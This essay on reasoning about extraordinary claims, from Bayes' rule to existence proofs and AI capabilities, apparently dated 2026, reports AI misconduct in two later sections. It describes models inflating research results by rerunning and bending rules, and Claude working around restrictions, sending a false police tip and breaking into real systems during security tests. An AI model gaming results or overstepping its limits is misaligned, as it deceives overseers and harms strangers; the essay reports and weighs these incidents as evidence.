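The rule is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

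The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, gives the example of Molly, who may be cheating. If she is as likely to wear a watch when she cheats as when she doesn't, the ratio is one. The watch is then consistent with cheating but isn't evidence of it, so seeing it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

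When the base rate is low, the ratio has to be large. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of skeptical forecasters ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A group of worried experts ended at 20%. In odds, 0.12% is 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012014, and

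0.25 ÷ 0.0012014 ≈ 208.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. A worried expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to come down to 0.12%. The two groups had discussed the question with each other, so the 208 measures how far apart their starting points and their readings of the evidence were, rather than facts that one side was missing.

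### Why a persuasive story is weak evidence

Suppose that ten of 1,000 novelty claims are true, and that 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones come with a plausible mechanism. Then nine true claims and 198 false ones have a mechanism, so a claim with a plausible mechanism is true 9 times out of 207, or about 4% of the time. That is more than four times the base rate of 1%, but the claim is still very likely false.

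Finding a mechanism for every true claim would hardly help, since only ten of the 208 claims with a mechanism would be true, which is still about 5%. The result depends mostly on how many false claims get through. Suppose listeners demand an objective test that 90% of true claims pass but only 0.5% of false ones do. Nine true claims and about five false ones would then pass, so a claim that passes would be true about 65% of the time.

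These figures are made up, but the 20% is not unreasonable, since bankers and economists found plausible mechanisms for the booms of the 1920s, the 1970s and the 2000s. An X-ray showing a broken leg is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone with a sound leg would have an X-ray that showed a break.

The claimant also has to name the test beforehand. If twenty independent tests are available and each lets through 0.5% of false claims, about 10% of false claims will pass at least one, so someone who reports only a test the claim passed offers fairly weak evidence.

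### When the doubt is about the class

Sometimes the question is whether the base rate applies at all. Suppose a commuter's train has been canceled on 1% of days, none of which fell during a strike. A colleague now says that the drivers may strike tomorrow. The commuter thinks there is a 10% chance that the colleague is right, and that a strike would stop half the trains. The chance of a cancellation is then

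(0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.059, or 5.9%.

This mixture formula averages the forecasts for each situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. It suits cases where the old record could not have contained the new mechanism. If the commuter's records had included strikes, the 1% would already reflect them, and it would be better to start from the 1% and apply Bayes' rule to the colleague's warning.

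The two treatments can give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 100. Suppose only one train in 10,000 had ever been canceled. The mixture formula still gives 5.0%, because nearly all of that probability comes from the possible strike. But a persuasive story with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the example of the 1,000 claims, would raise one in 10,000 to only 0.045%. The results differ because Bayes' rule uses the low base rate as evidence against this particular claim, whereas in the mixture formula it describes only days without strikes.

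So the result depends heavily on where the 10% came from. The commuter can ask how often such rumors have been right. Someone with a novel mechanism should likewise check the record of claims to see how often plausible mechanisms turn out to be real. If about 4% do, the credence should be 4%, and the mixture formula gives about 3% instead of 5.9%. People who pick 10% because it sounds modest can give any disaster a probability of several percent.

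The formula also poses a problem for the skeptical forecasters. A forecaster who sees even a 1% chance that the worried experts' 20% is right has to put the risk at 0.2% or more. To stay at 0.12%, she must be more than 99% sure that they are wrong. The record of failed predictions of doom might justify that much confidence, but only if she thinks AI belongs with those predictions, which is the point in dispute.

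### Hume, Sagan and everyday evidence

In his classic 1748 essay on miracles, the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Suppose an event has a prior chance of one in a million, and a witness would report it one time in a thousand when it hadn't happened. Even if the witness would certainly report the event if it did happen, by Bayes' rule the odds after a report are still about a thousand to one against it.

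Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly, since it would take very strong testimony to establish something so unlike anything he had seen. But the prince was wrong, and the mixture formula shows how he could have done better. He had only seen water in a hot country, which was little evidence of how it behaves in cold ones. Hume partly recognized this when he distinguished events that contradict experience from events that merely lie outside it. Most novelty claims, like the reports of frost, describe events that lie outside experience.

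Carl Sagan said in his 1980 television series *Cosmos* that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is right if "extraordinary" evidence means evidence with a high likelihood ratio, but it need not be spectacular. Mark Xu argues in *Strong evidence is common* that people get such evidence all the time. When he tells a stranger his name, the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license says "Mark Xu." At most one person in a million has that name, so hearing it gave the stranger evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

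Richard Price, the friend who had Bayes's essay published, had made a similar objection to Hume. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet we believe an ordinary person who tells us what it was. Suppose there are a million tickets, and a witness reports the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When he is wrong, he is equally likely to name any of the 999,999 other tickets, so he would name ticket 79 by mistake only about once in a hundred million draws. If he says ticket 79 won, it very probably did.

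Suppose instead that he owns ticket 79, and that whenever he gives a false report he says his own ticket won. The likelihood ratio falls from about 99 million to 99, and the chance that his ticket won is about one in 10,000. His report was strong evidence before only because his false reports were spread over a million numbers. Predictions that a technology will change everything are more like the ticket holder's report, because people who are wrong about different technologies tend to make the same prediction.

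A single observation can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *Weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, gives the example of a person who answers "no" when asked whether they are evil, which is fairly strong evidence that they speak English but only weak evidence that they aren't evil. Similarly, people who watch an AI model fix a difficult bug can be nearly certain that it can fix that bug, but they learn much less about how such models will affect employment.

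### Evidence counted twice

Several modest pieces of evidence can combine into a large likelihood ratio. Three independent expert reports, each with a ratio of 6, have a combined ratio of 216, enough to raise a probability from 0.12% to about 21%. But if the second and third experts got their opinions from the first, the three reports count as only one, so the combined ratio is 6 and the probability rises only to 0.7%.

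Real evidence usually lies between these extremes. In the discussion of Xu's essay, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, said people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence and ignoring the correlations between them. He disagreed with a suggestion that a year of excellent returns is strong evidence that a trader is among the best 1%, since markets stay in the same pattern for long periods.

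Suppose each good month has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twelve independent good months have a combined ratio of about 130, which would raise the trader's probability from 1% to 57%. If a single rising market produced all twelve, they provide little more evidence than one month, and the probability is closer to 1.5%.

Arguments about AI often share sources. Ten essays warning of a catastrophe may all rely on the same thought experiment, and ten replies may cite the same few failed predictions. A reader can judge how much later writers add by looking for experiments, data or arguments they didn't get from earlier ones.

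### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to think of a careful report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance is

(chance if sound × chance of being sound) + (chance if flawed × chance of being flawed).

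This is the formula from the train example, with a flawed argument in place of the strike. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Most arguments have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Even a correct calculation may rest on incomplete physics. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. When Kelvin made his estimates, nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats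 rock from within.

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, for instance by producing a form of matter that converts everything it touches. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put this risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it reported.

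The collider's safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied heavily on the argument that natural collisions of the same kind happen all the time and have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed. With the flaw corrected, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

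For the larger collider at CERN, in Geneva, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of an argument. The paper Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings was more careful, and gave three arguments instead of a number:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
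- If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge either, and charged ones would have shown up in nature by their effects.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A disaster would require all three arguments to be wrong. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all were wrong would be one in a million. Adding an independent argument therefore gives far more assurance of safety than making the calculation in an existing argument more precise.

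The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is that, as they admit, we have very little idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. They therefore can't really say how dangerous the collider was. They also consider the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A remote possibility still needs a mechanism before it deserves much attention.

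The correction also applies to very confident predictions of disaster. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed, the overall chance is about 79%. The same doubt usually makes less difference to an estimate near 50%.

### Arguments with many steps

Some forecasters reach a tiny probability by multiplying the chances of many events that all seem necessary. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, does this for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It uses a demanding definition, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Its ten steps multiply as follows:

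| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Far more chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
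| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each about a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

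Yudkowsky says three habits distort estimates made by breaking a question into stages. People don't update enough when they imagine that the early stages have succeeded, they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. But calling the method a fallacy goes too far. One commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely broke questions into stages.

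An example shows how much the first habit matters. Suppose a project has five necessary steps, and there is a 30% chance that the field is in a fast period. Each step has a 90% chance of success in a fast period and a 20% chance in a slow one. Averaged over both, each step has a 41% chance, and multiplying the five chances together gives 1.2%. The correct chance that all five succeed is 17.7%, nearly all of it from the fast period. Each success makes it more likely that the period is fast, so the chances for the five steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded, are 41%, 66%, 83%, 88% and 90%, and few people would estimate the last three that high.

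*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* acknowledges this problem and states that each of its probabilities assumes success on the earlier steps. In the forum discussion of the paper, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, further objected that many of the steps are not separate requirements, because progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can manage with clumsier robots. He compared the paper's method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1 in 32, on the grounds that each quantity must be above its own average. The correct chance is 1 in 2, because a high value can offset a low one.

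Ted Sanders, one of the paper's two authors, later agreed that counting some scenarios they had left out would give "much higher numbers," and that they might have overestimated the danger from a war over Taiwan. The paper's framework could also be wrong, and someone who would put the chance at 20% in that case has to be about 97% sure of the framework to stay below 1%.

Several of the paper's assumptions look too pessimistic three and a half years later. In 2023 the paper said that clearly nobody had the algorithms for AGI, but AI systems now do part of their own developers' work, much of it for well under $25 an hour. The paper gave low odds that running costs would fall far enough, largely because of a comparison with the brain that, by Christiano's reading, assumed 1 to 10 million computer operations for every signal that passes between two neurons. Christiano objected that machines already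 matched people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing this implied, and the same is now true of programming. Chips and power also look like less of an obstacle now that companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centers.

The assumptions about physical work have held up better. AI can practice mathematics and programming on thousands of problems at once because a computer checks the answers, but it can't learn to teach children to swim that way. According to the paper, plenty of people would operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hired them, which suggests that hardware as well as software was holding robots back.

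Treating the first three steps as certain and keeping the other estimates would raise the paper's answer from 0.4% to about 10%. Even that is probably too low. The authors rated war and other disruptions as serious threats partly because they expected AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come near the deadline, with little time to recover from a delay. If AGI is likely to come earlier, the chances of avoiding such disruptions should rise too. The under-1% figure no longer looks defensible, though there is still a good deal of room for doubt because the definition of AGI covers nearly all physical work.

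The same error can make an outcome look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about lists of alternative routes to an outcome, any one of which would be enough to produce it. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be barely above 10%.

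In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist about AI argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI is too powerful to correct, and that developers won't solve all of the resulting problems on the first try. With a 95% chance of solving each one, they would have only a 29% chance of solving all twenty-four. A doubter asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, now in an argument for doom. It is the fallacy if one good method would solve most of the problems together, or if some of the failures wouldn't be fatal, so the pessimist needs to show that the problems are separate and that each of them is fatal.

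## Existence proofs and working prototypes

One genuine example, or existence proof, is enough to show that something can be done, however many attempts have failed. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, because nobody can observe a genuine instance of something impossible.

An existence proof shows that something is possible. It leaves open how to do it, when it will happen, how much it will cost and what the consequences will be. A working prototype narrows these down, because somebody has already found a way to do it and paid for it.

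### From moonshine to the atomic bomb

By 1903 physicists knew that atoms hold a great deal of energy. Radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight in ice every hour for centuries, but nobody could make it release that heat faster.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine." He had good grounds. The year before, two of his Cambridge colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used much more energy than it produced.

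Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and, by his own account, thought of a way around the problem while crossing a street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. Szilard realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. After years of looking, he wrote in December 1938 to tell the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that it was no longer worth keeping.

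That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element just over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two.

The remaining question was whether the split released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. According to Szilard, Enrico Fermi called this a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured about two or more neutrons for each nucleus that split.

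A bomb still looked impractical to many physicists. Niels Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and he thought separating enough of it would take the resources of a whole country. Frisch and Peierls made a bomb look more feasible in 1940, although their estimate of the uranium-235 needed was far too low.

On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. It held about fifty tons of uranium and uranium oxide, ran at half a watt, and showed that people could start and control a chain reaction. A bomb needed a much faster reaction in nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, which took enormous factories to make. The project cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

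A skeptic about chain reactions should have changed his mind in the spring of 1939. Rutherford was right that firing protons at nuclei was a poor way to produce energy, and his only mistake was ruling out every other method. Szilard's 1933 idea justified a search but not much confidence, because he needed an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed, and five years of failing to find one gave reason to doubt that it existed. Once physicists had counted the neutrons released by fission, they had measured the main steps of the reaction, and the remaining questions were about engineering and money.

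It was reasonable for much longer to doubt that anybody would finish a bomb during the war, probably until the factories began to deliver in early 1945. But some people kept doubting until the explosion. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said in 1945 that the bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. His expertise was in chemical explosives, which were the wrong reference class.

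The physicists managed all this without knowing of a natural example, although one existed. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions nearly two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained about 3% uranium-235 and groundwater slowed the neutrons. So the lack of a known example in nature is poor evidence that something is impossible.

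### Birds, the sun and the ribosome

Even a familiar natural example may be little help in designing a machine that does the same thing. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, and for centuries inventors copied them by building flapping wings, which human muscles were too weak to power. Around 1800 George Cayley, an English engineer, proposed separating lift from propulsion, which a bird's wing provides together. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with fixed wings, propellers and a light gasoline engine. Ten weeks earlier, *The New York Times* had guessed in an editorial, based on the evolution of birds, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

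The sun made fusion power look easier to achieve than it was. It has run on fusion for billions of years, but its method is useless in a power station. Gravity holds its core together, and fusion there is so slow that a cubic meter produces only a few hundred watts, about as much as an active compost heap. Engineers have to use other fuels, heat them to several times the temperature of the sun's core, and confine them with magnets or lasers. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laser experiment finally got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers had put in, but running the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the fuel released.

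The ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order a strand of RNA specifies. It proves that one kind of programmable molecular machine is possible. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler used it to support a much larger claim, that engineers could make other kinds, and eventually "assemblers" that could build almost anything atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that ribosomes work in water and make only biological materials, so they don't show that any such machine could make steel or a silicon crystal. Forty years after the book, chemists can design new proteins, but nobody has built a general assembler.

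### The human brain

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and can learn physics, run a company or write a novel. Unless intelligence depends partly on something nonphysical, matter in the right arrangement can be generally intelligent. The brain is the oldest existence proof for artificial general intelligence, and a good one. But it doesn't show that a digital computer can be such an arrangement, or that anything can be much more intelligent than a person. Those claims need other evidence, as Drexler's did.

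Some critics object that the brain is a misleading example because it is so efficient. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can use 1,000, and a large model needs many chips. This is an objection about cost, and the cost may be bearable. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $20 an hour for electricity, less than many skilled workers earn. (The chips would cost extra, as would training the model in the first place.)

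Evolution raises a harder problem, because engineers can't repeat the search that produced the human brain. Natural selection tried out an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. One reply is that engineers don't have to repeat it, because selection rewards survival and reproduction and produced intelligence as a by-product, whereas engineers can aim at intelligence directly. The guess about flying machines was wrong because it didn't account for this difference.

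However, nobody knows how lucky evolution's search was. As in the collider case, only the lucky planets have observers, so we would find ourselves with brains even if evolution produced them on one planet in a trillion. Crows and octopuses can both solve problems they have never met before, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, so at least part of the path to intelligence was probably not a fluke, though the rest might have been.

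The last objection is that brains develop in bodies. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and may learn much else by moving around among other people. But people born with severe paralysis have grown up to write books. They could still see, hear and talk with others, but their example shows that intelligence doesn't require a fully working body. Engineers can also give a machine cameras and arms. The objection works better as a forecast of which abilities will come late, since AI has so far advanced much faster in mathematics than in housework.

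### What AI systems did in 2026

We no longer need to cite the brain as proof that machines could do some kinds of mental work, because machines already do them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can do on hard problems. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best fast method guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more would be as hard as solving the problem exactly.

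Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her, found the paper horribly written and its central construction bizarre and completely new. Another problem on the list, which Aaronson helped pose in 2007, turned out to have the opposite answer from the one most experts expected. The models were therefore doing more than writing up what specialists already believed.

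Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that a known formula very closely approximates the number of primes up to any point. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

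Understanding the proof will take longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) posted his own successful check and a 265-page draft explanation for human readers, which rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. But a proof can serve as an existence proof even if nobody understands it, just as birds showed that flight was possible before anyone understood lift.

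An example has to be genuine, so checking matters. Aaronson (2026) noted on November 20, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

The models needed different amounts of human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, while the Riemann proof better indicates how hard a problem it can solve with help. More than one company has models with this ability. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026),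 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs reach slightly different bounds.

AI agents have also rewritten large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its coding assistant, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The project took three and a half months and about $120,000 in AI fees. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a team would once have needed a year or two.

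All these tasks have answers that are easy to check. Lean checks proofs automatically, and engineers can run a rewritten program beside the old one to see whether they behave alike. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The results prove that AI can do original and very difficult work of this kind. They are weaker evidence that it can run a school or choose a research program, where nobody can tell for months or years whether an attempt has succeeded.

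Some skeptics said in advance what would persuade them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues thought an AI takeover wildly implausible without warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment and machines solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks both signs have now appeared, and has no patience for people who keep replacing them with new ones. Anyone who named those signs should change their mind, and a substitute invented afterward is an ad hoc rescue. But the signs are not equally good evidence for a takeover. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is overwhelming evidence that machines can do mathematics but only modest evidence that they will take over the world.

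### Tests of AI doing AI research

A prototype of AI improving AI would be a system that invents better training methods without help. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the closest thing to a direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, with no internet access, to invent a technique for post-training. This is the later stage of training, in which a model that has already learned from a mass of text practices particular skills. The benchmark was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

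On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Suppose a useless change leaves a model's true score at 50, and luck typically moves each run about a point up or down. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5 on average, which looks like an improvement. The models' notes show that they knew this, with Fable 5 describing its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

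Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better but still fell short of it. Evidently they had trouble carrying out a known idea, not just finding one.

The test covered only one invention, and it was demanding because Epoch AI picked a method that had worked. Most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would probably not have matched it either. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that support the same conclusion. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

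Models do better on narrower parts of the job. Fable found a way to train a standard small image classifier in 1.83 seconds, when the record was 1.98, but it bent the rules so often that people had to regrade much of its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the settings and chips for another model's post-training and then ran the script. This is useful work, but Sol was running a training process rather than inventing a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

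The Chicago reactor worked because each nucleus that split caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. The corresponding number for AI is how much further improvement each improvement brings about. Nobody has measured it, and nobody can with a test that ends after a single invention. AI research in late 2026 resembles nuclear physics in the first weeks of 1939, when physicists had discovered fission but didn't yet know whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

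### Unintended actions by AI models

There is also some evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. It submitted forms it should have left alone and worked around restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, a model asked to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal effects.

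The company considers four earlier incidents more serious. In these, Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but that a setup mistake had left the models online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem.

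Confusion about the simulation explains only part of this. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

Even so, these incidents are far from a prototype of catastrophe. For people to lose control of an AI for good, it would have to pursue an aim they don't share, conceal this, gather resources, and keep going while they tried to stop it. Anthropic found that in the security incidents a single copy of Claude was working on the exercise it had been given, without recruiting other agents or hiding what it did, and that in some cases it tried to stop. The incidents do demonstrate one component of a catastrophe, which is that a model doing its assigned job will sometimes go past a limit and affect strangers.

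Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude did much of the reviewing and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

Researchers can't build a full prototype of a catastrophe without causing one, so they can only test the parts. Anthropic has staged situations in which models altered records or hid a code change, so that researchers could measure concrete behavior instead of discussing abstract fears. A staged case shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. It is also hard to infer the risk of catastrophe from these parts. A physicist in 1939 who knew how many neutrons each fission released could calculate the effect of eighty doublings of a chain reaction, but no theory connects a model wrongly submitting a form to a loss of control.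 This should trouble anyone who is confident either that disaster is coming or that it isn't.

### From natural example to deployed system

The nuclear case suggests a ranking, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it settles | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural example | Something of the kind is possible | Radium gives off energy from its atoms |
| Working component | One link in a proposed route holds | A splitting uranium nucleus releases two or more neutrons |
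| Prototype | The whole route works on a small scale | The Chicago reactor |
| Full-scale test | It works at the size that matters | The explosion in New Mexico |
| Deployed system | What it costs, how reliable it is, and some of its consequences | Power stations and arsenals |

A component can be much stronger evidence than its rank suggests if a good theory connects it to the whole, as one did for the neutron count in 1939, but it may be weak evidence without such a theory.

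How far AI has been demonstrated depends on the claim. In mathematics it has passed a full-scale test, and companies already use programs that agents rewrote. For office work in general it is still a prototype. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. For AI that improves itself and AI that escapes human control, only components exist.

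A component or prototype may soon become a full-scale system. The Chicago reactor ran at half a watt, and less than two years later a reactor in Washington State was designed to run at 250 million watts. So it matters how fast the AI prototypes are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

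## Measured trends

The rate at which a prototype is improving helps predict when it will work at full scale. A measured trend can therefore support a claim about something that has never happened.

Suppose a town beside a river has never flooded. At noon the water is two meters below the top of the levee, and an engineer says it will come over tonight. The town's history counts against her claim, but she has good reasons for it. The town has always used the same gauge to judge the river, so she didn't pick a measure to suit her claim. Its hourly readings go back years, and they show the water rising 20 centimeters an hour since dawn. She knows the rise is caused by heavy rain upstream, which is still falling. She also knows that the town will flood for the first time if the water passes the top of the levee, and at this rate it will get there in ten hours.

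Her case would be weaker without any one of these. If she reported only the fastest-rising of thirty gauges, the rise might be a fluke. If she had only an hour of readings, they might reflect a passing barge. If she didn't know about the rain, she couldn't say whether the rise would last into the night. And without the height of the levee, she would know only that the river was rising, which is common.

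### Solar power

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,400 gigawatts by 2023. The agency calls such figures scenarios because they assume particular government policies, but many people used them as forecasts.

Forecasts of cost were just as far off. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compiles 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate reduces the cost by 80%, compared with about a quarter at the average projected rate.

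Since the 1970s, solar panels had become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made, and anyone who had continued that curve would have forecast much better. Many manufactured goods follow this pattern, known as Wright's law, because manufacturers improve with practice. Cheaper panels also sell better, which brings the next doubling sooner. Something should also change once a new solar plant undercuts a new coal or gas plant, which happened in many sunny countries by about 2020.

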